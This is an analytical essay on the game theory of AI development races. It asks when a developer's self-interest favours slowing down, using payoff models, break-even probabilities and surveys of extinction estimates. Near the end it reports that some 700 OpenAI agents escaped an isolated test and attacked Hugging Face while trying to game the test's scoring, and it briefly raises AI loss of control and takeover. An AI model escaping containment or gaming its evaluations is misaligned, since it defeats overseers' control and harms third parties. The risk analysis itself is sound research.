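# When slowing down serves an AI developer's own interest, even in a race

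## What the slowing-down argument claims

Several companies, most of them American or Chinese, are trying to build AI systems that equal or surpass people at almost all mental work. Many of the people building these systems see some chance of a catastrophe that they could not control and that would harm them along with everyone else. That risk would seem to give each company a reason to be careful for its own sake. The usual explanation for why companies are not careful is that they are in a race, in which each developer or state tries to reach very powerful AI before its rivals and anyone who hesitates gives up the lead.

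People who make the slowing-down argument dispute that explanation. They think a developer with a more than trivial chance of wrecking itself may do better by going slower or spending more on safety, even with a rival close behind. The argument considers only what is best for the party that decides, whether a firm, the person who runs it or a state, and ignores harm to others. Counting that harm would make the case for caution much easier, but it would not answer an executive or a minister who says the competition does not allow caution.

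The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing" in September 2026. Pacing means advancing capabilities no faster than safety work can keep up with, rather than stopping. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the call, and more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

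### If we slow down, someone worse wins

The blogger Scott Alexander gave a careful version of the common view in August 2022, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*. He argued that if people worried about AI treated AI companies the way environmental activists treat oil companies, the campaign would most affect the companies that could be shamed, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The lead would then pass to firms such as Facebook that cared less about safety. He asked whether we would prefer that OpenAI reach superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in 2040, Facebook in 2044, or China in 2048. He thought OpenAI would at least try whatever safety methods existed by then. Alexander admitted that he had made the dates up, and that the answer could change if the careless developer would take thirty years longer than the careful one, because safety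 research might advance enormously in the meantime.

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), by Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, collects Alexander's objections and others that came up in her conversations. The first three below are her summary of his.

- Slowing down loses an arms race. It would mostly hold back the United States, or the most careful companies, and the reckless would arrive first.
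- Coordinating the whole world is too hard. Some countries are large, frightening and difficult to talk to.
- Campaigning for slower AI betrays the AI researchers who are friends of the safety community, and their friendship helps to keep safety on the companies' agenda.
- Delay is futile, because the same end comes a few years later.
- Persuading AI professors of the danger, let alone a large part of humanity, is absurdly ambitious.
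- Humanity cannot refuse to build powerful AI forever.
- Fast progress is safer. It may come more smoothly, it may force slower progress later, and safety research may work best just before the dangerous systems arrive.
- Particular ways of slowing cost too much. A safety researcher who refuses to work on capabilities, for example, gives up useful training and a voice inside the companies.
- Advanced AI would reduce other threats to human survival by more than it adds.
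- Regulators do not understand the technology and will regulate it badly.

Grace answered the charge that slowing down is futile by listing valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution or on ethical grounds, including nuclear energy, human cloning and much medical research. She could "go either way" on particular measures and mainly wanted people to stop dismissing the subject.

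Most of the list concerns whether a campaign to slow AI would do the world any good. A purely selfish developer could ignore the objections about friendships and ignorant regulators, but not the one about the arms race, which carries the most weight with executives and government officials. Alexander seems to have shifted his view on this since. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a critic's reply on Strange Loop Canon, summarises a later essay in which Alexander argued that safety work would not make the United States fall behind China.

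*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs the case for states to race before arguing against it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. The paper identifies four assumptions behind the case for racing: AGI is feasible soon; whoever controls it while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control over everyone else; a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage; and some other actor is already racing, or probably will. Many people who hold this view also accept that AGI could escape human control but would still rather face that danger while in the lead, so simply telling them that the technology is dangerous won't change their minds.

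### Racing, and being rewarded for racing

Grace's shortest reply, in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), is that "going fast is not clearly good, even selfishly". This allows that going fast is sometimes good. She mainly wants to separate two claims that are easily confused when people use the word "race". The first, that many people are building AI as fast as they can, is a fact. The second, that doing so best serves their own interests, may or may not be true.

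To show that what people are doing can differ from what the incentives reward, Grace imagines a room of chess champions playing ferociously at an event where all the prizes go to winners at checkers. They are clearly playing chess, but the event is not a chess tournament in the sense that matters to someone who wants a prize. In her other analogy, which gives the piece its title, several cities are each rushing to haul a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies do the same and outclass them with the contents. Nobody knows whether a given horse holds treasure or enemy soldiers. The question is whether seeing other cities haul in horses is a good enough reason to haul in the biggest one.

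The distinction matters because people use the race to excuse risky choices. If winning really is vital, a developer has grounds for imposing large risks on others, and also for giving up on agreements, since everyone else must be just as committed to winning. But both excuses depend on the rewards having the structure of a race, and the fact that developers are racing doesn't show that they do.

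A defender of the common view can point out that the people who run AI companies are well informed, so if they all hurry, that is some evidence that hurrying pays. But it may pay only for them personally. Grace observed in TIME in 2023 that researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune may care a great deal whether Meta beats Microsoft when hardly anyone else does. Racing could then suit the person at the top while being a poor bet for the firm or the country, so it matters whose self-interest is in question.

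The Trojan horse comparison also makes restraint look safer than it is. A Trojan horse ruins only the city that takes it in, so a neighbouring city that leaves its own horse outside is safe. In an AI catastrophe, as defined above, a developer that held back still suffers if a rival's system escapes control. Grace's image in the TIME essay fits better. A crowd stands on thin ice with riches on the far shore, and if the ice breaks under one person, everyone falls in. They could all get across by stepping carefully, but one person reasons that Bob might sprint, and that he could sprint more carefully than Bob.

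### Two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has standard names for the two situations people have in mind here.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. For example, two cafés on the same street might each be deciding whether to open on Sundays. If only one opens, it takes the other's regulars. If both open, they divide the customers they already had and lose their day off. So each café opens, whatever it expects the other to do, even though both would prefer that neither opened. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find that the case for racing to AGI centres on this structure.

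In a stag hunt, each side does best to hold back if the other holds back, and to race if the other races. The name comes from Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Two neighbours whose shared drive is under snow face the same kind of choice. If both dig, they clear it in half an hour and drive to work. If only one digs, that person can't clear it and misses the bus as well. Each does better to dig if the other digs, and to catch the bus if the other has already left for it. In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms describes the game as a tension between risk and mutual benefit that raises a question of trust.

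A promise is more reliable when neither side has a reason to break it. Two cafés that agree to close on Sundays each still have a reason to open, while two neighbours who agree to dig have no reason to back out as long as each trusts the other to dig.

Grace argues that the chance of destruction determines which of these games AI developers are in. If the chance is very small, they are in the commonly assumed arms race, a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If it is higher, each should do whatever its rival does, and if destruction is nearly certain, nobody should build. She compares this last case to eating sand, which almost everyone avoids without a treaty because hardly anyone would gain by it. The probabilities that separate these cases depend on the payoffs.

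### Three claims that people run together

"Slowing down pays" can mean at least three things:

- Joint slowing: both sides end up better off if both slow than if both race.
- Slowing alone: one side ends up better off by slowing while its rival carries on at full speed.
- Shifting effort: one side ends up better off by moving people, money and computing power from capabilities to safety, within the same overall budget.

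The weakest claim is that developers do better if they all slow down than if they all race. This is true in a prisoner's dilemma and usually in a stag hunt, so someone who firmly believes in the arms race can accept it and keep racing. But it isn't true of every race. The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is a dilemma only if the risk of ruin that builds up from carelessness can exceed about 13 percent. Below that, two players who are always careless earn more than two who are always careful.

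A joint slowdown may not last even if both sides would gain from it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint about states and superintelligence, uses two thresholds for each state. The first is how bad a catastrophe must be before a state should pause if its rival also pauses. The second is how bad it must be before the state should pause even if its rival races. When the stakes lie between the two thresholds for both states, they are in a stag hunt, and a mutual pause is stable once they trust each other. When the stakes are too low, a race is the only stable outcome, and this can be true even if both states admit that the race will probably end in ruin.

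The case for slowing down alone needs the strongest assumptions. If a developer slows and its rival does not, the rival still reaches dangerous systems at about the same time and with about the same precautions. The cautious developer remains exposed to any catastrophe, and if none occurs, the rival gets the benefits of winning. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) formalizes this worry. A catastrophe that strikes both sides cancels out of the comparison between moving now and waiting, which leaves only the fear that the other side will get there first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that racing is in nobody's interest, but they take the worry seriously enough to decline to say what a state should do if it were certain that its opponent would race no matter what. They add that no state can ever be certain of that.

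The cancellation works only if a developer's own choice barely changes the chance of catastrophe. The choice could matter more if the danger grows with each additional party that hurries, or if the developer that slows is in the lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk at any moment depends on how far the most capable system is ahead of safety. A leader who pauses stops that gap from growing, at least until the rival catches up, whereas a follower who pauses does not change the current risk. Fudenberg and Koh also show that a firm can pause alone and benefit from its rival's wish to avoid disaster. This benefit depends on the rival taking the danger seriously and acting accordingly.

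A developer that moves staff from capabilities to safety loses ground, as it would by slowing down, but the added safety work makes its own system less likely to fail if it wins. There may also be spillover, the share of one developer's safety work that also makes its rival's AI safer, which delay alone cannot provide. Grace used a separate simple model for each choice. In the first, each player divides its effort between safety and capabilities. In the second, each player picks a speed, and the amount of safety work does not depend on their choices. With one set of numbers that she thought most people would read as a reason to race, a developer's best choice in the first model was to put all its effort into safety, even though its rival was putting everything into capabilities. That result depends heavily on the example's assumption that half of the safety work spills over to the rival.

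If slowing down alone serves a developer's interest, shifting effort to safety research usually should too, since the developer falls behind by the same amount and gains more. The reverse does not follow, though the two claims are easy to confuse. In a 2023 interview, Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, Grace said that going as slowly as possible is quite plausibly in a party's interest even if the other side is going as fast as it can. Her reason was that slower progress, or more safety research before the decisive moment, makes the other side's victory less dangerous. One side's safety research can have that effect on its own, but slower progress can have it only if progress as a whole slows, which one party's restraint does not guarantee.

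She also raised a complication that weighs against sharing. A rival might be too frightened to build such a system until it learns how to control one, and might then build it and take over. Sceptics object more bluntly that a developer who shifts effort to safety work will fall behind for little benefit if the work adds little safety or if little of it reaches the rival.

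## Writing down the payoffs: is it really an arms race?

Simple arithmetic is enough to check the claim that the chance of destruction decides which game AI developers are in. In her 2022 essay, Grace set up three games in which two players simultaneously choose whether to build. Building costs 1 unit, and each player owns things worth 10 units. They can only build or hold back, whereas a real developer can also choose how careful to be.

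### Three games with the same numbers

The plain arms race involves only weapons, and whoever ends up with more of them takes everything the other player owns. A player who builds alone gains 10 but uses up 1 on weapons, finishing at 9, while the other player finishes at −10. If both build, neither can take anything and both finish at −1. If neither builds, both stay at 0. Each player does better by building whatever the rival does, getting 9 instead of 0 if the rival holds back and −1 instead of −10 if the rival builds. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both players end up building and finish at −1 when they could have finished at 0.

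Grace then changed one rule so that any building at all destroys everything, a version she calls the suicide race. A builder ends on −11 and a player who held back ends on −10. Holding back is now better whatever the rival does, though if the rival builds, it is better only by the 1 unit saved.

Grace says that few people expect near-certain disaster, so her last game puts the chance of destruction at 50% if anyone builds. Players who survive are back in the ordinary arms race, and the expected payoffs are halfway between those of the other two games. A lone builder has an expected payoff of −1, which is worse than the 0 from holding back as well. But if the other player builds, holding back loses 10 for certain, while building too has an expected loss of 6. Each player does best to copy the other, which makes the game a stag hunt.

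| Payoff to one player | Arms race | Certain disaster | 50% chance of disaster | Chance p of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Builds alone | 9 | −11 | −1 | 9 − 20p |
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 | −1 − 10p |
| Holds back while the rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

Grace worked out only the 50% case. The last column of the table extends her numbers to any chance p. A lone builder gets 9 with probability 1 − p and −11 with probability p, for an expected payoff of 9 − 20p. This beats the zero from both holding back if p is below 45%. When both build, each expects −1 − 10p, which beats the −10 from holding back alone if p is below 90%. So the game is a prisoner's dilemma below 45% and a stag hunt from 45% to 90%. Above 90%, holding back is best whatever the other developer does.

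These percentages don't carry over to real AI, because Grace says she made up the parameters and that human extinction isn't really ten times as bad as the cost of the research. Her model also makes a catastrophe exactly as bad for a player as losing to the rival. If a catastrophe were a loss of 50 units instead, with everything else the same, the prisoner's dilemma would end at 15%. The upper threshold would stay at 90%, because a player whose rival is building faces the same catastrophe whether or not they build too.

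### The break-even probability

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, replaces the invented numbers with letters. W is the gain from winning the race, D is the size of the loss in a catastrophe, and p is the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. The model leaves out the cost of building. If nobody builds, nothing changes. If both build, each has an even chance of winning, and the loser loses W.

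Suppose both sides have paused and one of them is wondering whether to break the pause. With probability 1 − p it would succeed and gain W. With probability p it would lose control and suffer D. Its expected payoff from breaking out is therefore (1 − p)W − pD, while keeping the pause is worth 0. The two are equal when (1 − p)W = pD, and rearranging gives

p = W / (W + D).

This is the break-even probability for a party whose rival is holding back. Above it, neither side gains by breaking the pause, so a mutual pause is stable. The break-even probability is 50% if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad. Grace's 45% comes from the same formula after subtracting the 1 unit the builder gives up: (10 − 1) / (10 + 10).

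The post compares this to some people's fear, during the making of the atomic bomb, that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. Calculations before the first test showed that the chance was small. If the chance had been large enough, neither side would have wanted to set off a bomb while the other refrained, however useful the weapon was.

Fear of losing is the usual reason people give for racing, but the formula doesn't include the cost of losing because it applies to a party whose rival has paused, and a paused rival can't win. Making defeat worse therefore doesn't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

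It does make a stag hunt harder to play well, because a party that pauses while its rival secretly builds will pay that cost. In Grace's 50% game, holding back pays only for a player who thinks the rival is at least 80% likely to hold back too. In the post's model, with D nine times W and p at 20%, the required confidence is about 44%. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, it rises to about 62%. Exactly at the break-even probability, a party would have to be certain of its rival. (Neither Grace nor the post gives these figures, but they follow from the payoffs.)

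When the risk is very low, the game can become what game theorists call deadlock, in which a party prefers a race to a mutual pause. The post mentions two ways this can happen: losing may be less bad than winning is good, or one side may be more likely to win. With D at nine times W, a party with a 75% chance of winning would prefer the race to a joint pause at any risk below about 5%, while its rival would much rather pause. So a clear leader and a clear follower can be in different games even if they agree about the danger.

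### Choosing a speed

Governments rarely choose between building AGI and not building it. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that one of two countries will certainly build it. In their model, each country chooses between a normal pace and a faster one with less attention to risk. If either accelerates, both face greater expected harm from catastrophe. Each country must weigh that added harm against what it would gain by accelerating alone.

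Suppose that coming first is worth 10 units more than coming second, and that a country at the normal pace would still beat an accelerating rival 30% of the time. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 70%, which is worth 2 units. If the shared harm from acceleration is below 2 units, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 2, they are in a coordination game, in the report's terms, and a normal pace on both sides is stable. The better the slower country's chance of coming first, the less a country gains by accelerating alone, and the less harm it takes to make restraint stable. Mutual acceleration remains stable however large the harm, because a country that slows down alone still suffers the harm from its rival's acceleration.

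Even a prisoner's dilemma need not end in a race if the players meet repeatedly and can punish each other for breaking an agreement. But the arrival of AGI would end the game, so Abraham and colleagues add a version in which AGI may arrive in any round and the countries earn returns from ordinary AI until it does. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, the threat of permanent acceleration can keep both countries at the normal pace, provided they earn more from ordinary AI at that pace than they would if both accelerated. As AGI looks closer, those earnings count for less and the threat becomes a weaker deterrent.

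Katzke and Futerman (2025) also reject the prisoner's dilemma and describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma. They think the assumptions that might lead the United States to race also imply that racing is extremely dangerous, because it raises the risks of great power war and of losing control.

### When the rival is already building

The break-even formula applies only while the rival is holding back. If the rival builds regardless, a party that holds back has an expected payoff of −(1 − p)W − pD, because the rival either wins or destroys them both. If the party also builds, it is as likely to win as to lose when both survive, so its expected payoff is −pD. The catastrophe term is the same in both cases, so building is better by (1 − p)W, which is positive unless disaster is certain. In this model, a party therefore never gains by slowing down alone while the rival builds.

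Grace includes a conversation with friends that raises the same difficulty. She says there is no real incentive to race for mutual death. Her friends reply, correctly on these payoffs, that a little hope is enough if the other side is going to build anyway and their own side's victory would be a bit better than the other side's.

The paper *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* develops this cancellation into a theory of when parties deploy AGI. It defines two thresholds for the value of AGI. Above the preemption threshold, deploying is better than letting the rival deploy. Above the survival threshold, deploying is worth the risk in its own right. A "suicide region" lies between the two, where parties deploy even though they expect to be worse off than if nobody had. A worse catastrophe enlarges this region because it raises the survival threshold but not the preemption threshold.

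If we ignore the cost of investment and assume that the winner takes everything, the survival threshold is the break-even formula written another way. *Strategic Preemption* and the post therefore agree about the payoffs but make different assumptions about the rival. The post considers two sides who might both pause, while the paper considers a race already under way and takes the opponent's acceleration as given. The paper draws the same contrast between itself and the RAND model.

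Its comparison with nuclear weapons also depends on that choice. The paper argues that a more destructive nuclear war makes each side more reluctant to strike first, whereas a worse AI catastrophe has no such effect. But the nuclear calculation assumes that a side that waits will survive, while the AI calculation assumes that its rival will deploy. Applying the nuclear assumption to a winner-takes-all AI race makes the two formulas identical. The paper treats the cases differently because nobody can retaliate against a rival that has succeeded in building AGI. That explains why defeat would be final, but a rival that fears the catastrophe might still prefer not to deploy.

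An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that "the rational move is to ignore the risk" because the whole world shares the risk of extinction but only the winner gets the prize. It concedes that nobody would make an ordinary product with a 50% chance of exploding. Ignoring the risk makes sense for a party that is sure its rival will build, but if the rival would have held back, the party brings the risk on itself by building.

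A cost that falls on the builder alone does not cancel. Grace's 1-unit building cost is one example, and it is the only reason her players ever hold back against a builder. *Strategic Preemption* proposes creating such a cost by law. A developer would deposit a large sum before deploying AGI and lose it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. The deposit would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe to make a selfish developer as cautious as someone who cared equally about both sides, and the paper acknowledges that nobody could pay that much. A smaller deposit would still make deployment less attractive.

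### If each builder adds its own risk

So far, the chance of catastrophe has been p whether one side builds or both do. The post justifies this by assuming that the first superintelligence can defeat any later one or prevent anyone from building it, so only the winner's AI matters. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* drops that assumption. If the loser's AI can also escape control and cause a catastrophe, then at high enough risks each side may do best to hold back, regardless of what the other does.

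The comment gives no threshold, so the calculation here extends the post's model and is not one of its results. If each builder has an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe with two builders is 2p − p², because the world escapes only if both keep control. At p = 20%, the chance is 20% with one builder and 36% with two.

Take a party whose rival is building, and suppose again that the loser loses W. Holding back still gives it −(1 − p)W − pD. Building now gives it −(2p − p²)D. By joining in, it avoids a sure defeat in the cases where the rival keeps control, which is worth (1 − p)W. It also adds p(1 − p) to the chance of catastrophe, at a cost of p(1 − p)D. The extra danger outweighs the gain once

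p > W / D.

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, this threshold is about 11%. If p is 20%, a party that holds back expects to lose 2.6W and a party that builds expects to lose 3.24W. If there were only a single shared risk, the party that builds would expect to lose only 1.8W.

| Size of catastrophe compared with winning | Mutual pause is stable above | Slowing alone pays, one shared risk | Slowing alone pays, separate risks |
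|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (D = W) | 50% | Never | Never |
| 3 times as bad | 25% | Never | 33% |
| 9 times as bad | 10% | Never | 11% |
| 99 times as bad | 1% | Never | Just over 1% |

With D at nine times W, this single assumption shrinks the stag hunt to a band between 10% and 11%. Above that band, a selfish party should refuse to build even if it is certain that its rival will build. It might still lose the race or die in the rival's catastrophe, but building would make its prospects worse.

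The result is fragile, though. It again depends on how bad losing is. If defeat is three times as bad as winning is good, the threshold rises from 11% to 25%. It also depends on how dangerous a loser's AI is. If a loser's uncontrolled AI would cause a catastrophe only half the time, because the winner can sometimes contain it, the threshold is about 22%. If it would do so less than one time in nine, a developer never benefits from slowing down alone. Two developers who use similar methods may also fail for the same reason, in which case the second developer's AI adds little to the danger already created by the first.

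Separate risks seem more plausible if several very powerful systems exist side by side for years, each with its own chances to escape. A single shared risk fits better if the first success decides the race within weeks. The case for racing against a determined rival is therefore stronger for people who expect a sudden, decisive victory than for people who expect many powerful systems to coexist, who have more reason to stay out.

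Parties may also disagree about whose AI is more dangerous. A developer that trusts its own precautions more than its rival's has an added reason to win the race, which *Strategic Preemption* calls the saviour premium. The premium equals the difference in risk multiplied by D. If D is nine times W, a developer that thinks its own system is ten percentage points safer adds nine-tenths of W to its case for racing. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters again, this time in favour of haste, and the developers most afraid of disaster may hurry the most. Both sides can believe that their own system is safer, though at least one of them must be wrong.

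### Does deterrence need a risk above 50%?

The writer Hunter Ash, whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes, argued in 2026 that AI has no equivalent of nuclear deterrence. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and it keeps the peace by being able to retaliate. But for people who fear AGI, "Making it and 'firing' it are the same action", so a country that holds back has no way to retaliate. If its rival secretly builds AGI and keeps it under control, that country has lost. Ash concludes that the logic of deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

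He is right that the loser of an AI race could not retaliate. But the risk that a builder's own system will destroy it, even if the rival does nothing, might also discourage a first move. The post's model of nuclear war is also a stag hunt. Each side does better to refrain if the other refrains (0, against −2 for striking first and suffering retaliation), but better to strike if the other is going to strike anyway (−4 instead of −5).

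The break-even formula gives Ash's figure of 50% when a catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good. The threshold rises to 75% if a catastrophe is only a third as bad as winning is good. Some readers of the post thought winning might be worth that much, for example to a leader who hopes AI will save him from dying of old age. But for anyone who thinks extinction is at least nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10% or lower.

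"Well north" can be read more charitably. At the break-even probability, a pause works only if each party is certain the other will comply, so a cautious person would want some margin. Suppose Ash thinks catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, and wants a pause to be worth joining even for a party that thinks its rival is only one-third likely to comply. The risk would then have to be at least 75%. If he thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the same margin for distrust requires a risk of only 25%. Ash's numbers depend much more on how he weighs the two outcomes than on the lack of retaliation.

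His worry about building in secret is harder to answer, because a pause in a stag hunt lasts only while each side trusts the other to keep to it. The post calls verification and assurance the hard part, and Ash doubts that anyone could enforce a treaty.

The formula must also hold for both sides, using each side's own beliefs. Suppose both sides think a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, but one puts the risk at 20% and the other at 5%. The less worried side would break a pause, because 5% is below its break-even probability of 10%. If the risk is the same whether one side builds or both do, the worried side would expect this and do best to build too. If each builder adds its own risk, the worried side would still do better not to build.

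## Putting values on victory, defeat and catastrophe

The break-even probability depends on how bad a catastrophe would be relative to how good it would be to win. A company, the person who runs it and a country can each weigh these by their own interests and get very different results.

### A firm, its chief executive and a state

Under limited liability, the owners of a company can lose no more than the money they put into it. If the company does more damage than it can pay for, it goes bankrupt and the victims bear the rest. So a firm that counts only money can't lose more than its own future profits, however many people die. Economic models of research races usually set the limit lower still. As *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* points out, they assume a failed project costs a firm only what it invested.

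Suppose a firm is worth 1 unit now and would be worth 10 if it won the race. It would gain 9 by winning and lose 1 in a catastrophe, so the formula W / (W + D) gives a break-even probability of 90%.

The firm's chief executive would die along with everyone else. Extra money adds little to the life of someone who is already rich, so an executive might well consider dying nine times as bad as winning is good. That gives a break-even probability of 10%.

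A catastrophe could kill a state's whole population, and governments already have a way of valuing deaths. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones notes that US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, or roughly 180 years of an average American's consumption. If victory would bring each citizen the equivalent of 20 extra years of consumption, a catastrophe that killed everyone would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, or ninety times as bad if victory would bring only two extra years' worth.

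| Who decides | Gain from winning | Loss in a catastrophe | Loss divided by gain | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm that counts only profits | 9 times its present value | Its present value | 1/9 | 90% |
| Chief executive | 1 unit | 9 units | 9 | 10% |
| State, large prize | 20 years' consumption per person | 180 years' consumption per person | 9 | 10% |
| State, modest prize | 2 years' consumption per person | 180 years' consumption per person | 90 | About 1% |

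These numbers are illustrative, except for the value of a life. The firm's 90% also needs careful interpretation, because no person has the firm's preferences. Its shareholders and directors would die too, but a board that judges a plan only by its effect on the company's value leaves out its members' own deaths.

Once the damage from a disaster exceeds what a firm owns, limited liability means that any further harm costs the firm nothing. This matters more in disasters that most people survive, when there are still courts to award damages and shareholders to protect. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, above 10% if nothing changes.

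Defeat is also worse for some of these parties than for others. A firm that comes second may lose its business, and a state may end up under its rival's control. A defeated executive would still be alive and might benefit from whatever the winner invents. How bad defeat is doesn't change the break-even probability, but a party with less to fear from defeat needs less trust in its rival before it pauses. With a 20% risk and a catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good, the required confidence falls from about 44% to about 29% if the party loses nothing by being defeated.

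### How likely do people think a catastrophe is?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* collects statements by the heads of the AI companies on the probability of doom. Amodei and Musk have each put it at 10% or more. Altman and Hassabis have both criticised attempts to give a number, but Altman has said the chance is "not zero" and Hassabis has called it "probably non-negligible".

Some of their employees have been blunter. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that the companies were gambling with humanity's future. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, publicly backed him. The L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) adds an estimate, reportedly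 from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, of 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown.

The non-profit Palisade Research interviewed current and former staff of three leading AI companies. The Czech site SMARTmania reports in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared it to a coin toss. Palisade admits that its sample isn't representative, because it found people through its own contacts and safety staff are over-represented.

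A survey reaches people who aren't seeking publicity. Grace's AI Impacts published the fourth round of its survey of AI researchers in September 2026, and the Hungarian business site Portfolio reported the details in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses in December 2024, got replies from about 10%, and analysed answers from 1,580 respondents. It asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

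The low response rate may have biased the results, since worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. The team that ran the survey also thinks it under-represents researchers at the leading companies, who publish less than they used to. The wording of the question seems to matter less. AI Impacts assigns versions at random, according to its *FAQ*, and in 2023 the median for each of the three was either 5% or 10%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the same question and got a similar figure. This adds little, because Kauk warns that their answers probably echo published polls in their training data.

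Roussel and colleagues chose the 15% in their model of two states from between higher and lower survey estimates. They note that median forecasts of extinction are often around 5%, but that between 38% and 51% of the researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on that scale. An earlier survey had found a combined 31% chance of "bad or extremely bad outcomes". The 31% is weak support for their choice, because a bad outcome need not ruin the winner. The later AI Impacts results, with a median below 15% and a mean above it, fit better.

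In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about a narrower event, in which AI causes more than 10% of the people alive to die within five years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow. If progress is rapid, the estimates are 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100.

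| Who | When | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Musk | By August 2026 | AI catastrophe, no date given | 10% or more |
| Hubinger (Anthropic) | September 2026 | Extinction within ten years | Over 10% |
| Irving (formerly OpenAI, Google DeepMind) | 2026 | Extinction, no date given | About 50% |
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 10%, mean 18% |
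| Forecasting Research Institute panel | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Roussel and colleagues | May 2026 | Catastrophe if a state races | 15% |

The formula needs the chance that the winner loses control if somebody builds very powerful AI, and none of the surveys asks exactly that. A respondent who says 10% may be counting the possibility that nobody ever builds it. If she puts that possibility at 50% and sees no danger without such AI, her chance of catastrophe given that somebody builds it is 20%. But her 10% may also include people using AI as a weapon, which is a different problem from losing control of it.

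Even so, the estimates are high enough to matter to some decision-makers. A 15% risk is above the break-even probability for the executive and both states in the first table, but far below the firm's 90%. An executive has a selfish reason to want a joint pause if they put the risk at 10% or more and think dying would be over nine times as bad as winning would be good.

### The case for a very low number

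Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is the best-known of those who think the danger is tiny. He argues that language models, the technology behind most of the current race, will not lead to human-level intelligence.

Others doubt that even very clever software could kill everyone. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* cites Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology. He compares making a deadly virus to building a Lego model without instructions, because the order, temperature and surroundings all have to be right and one misplaced piece can make it collapse. If it were easy, he says, designing drugs would be easy too. An AI that wanted to wipe out humanity would need many such steps to work while people tried to stop it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now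 Institute, objects to the forecasts themselves because scientific claims should be falsifiable.

Khlaaf's objection is fair, but it applies equally to very small numbers, because nobody can test a claim of 0.01% either. Events in 2026 have also made it harder to argue that AI systems will stay where their developers put them. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test and attacked the company Hugging Face. About 700 took part, mainly to find out how the test was scored and beat it, according to SMARTmania. But the attack was far less serious than killing everyone, and Xing's doubts about biology still stand.

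A developer that puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% should break a pause unless a catastrophe would be at least 999 times as bad as winning would be good. None of the deciders in the first table comes close to that ratio. This developer would have little selfish reason to slow down to reduce the risk of extinction, though it might still do safety work to please its customers.

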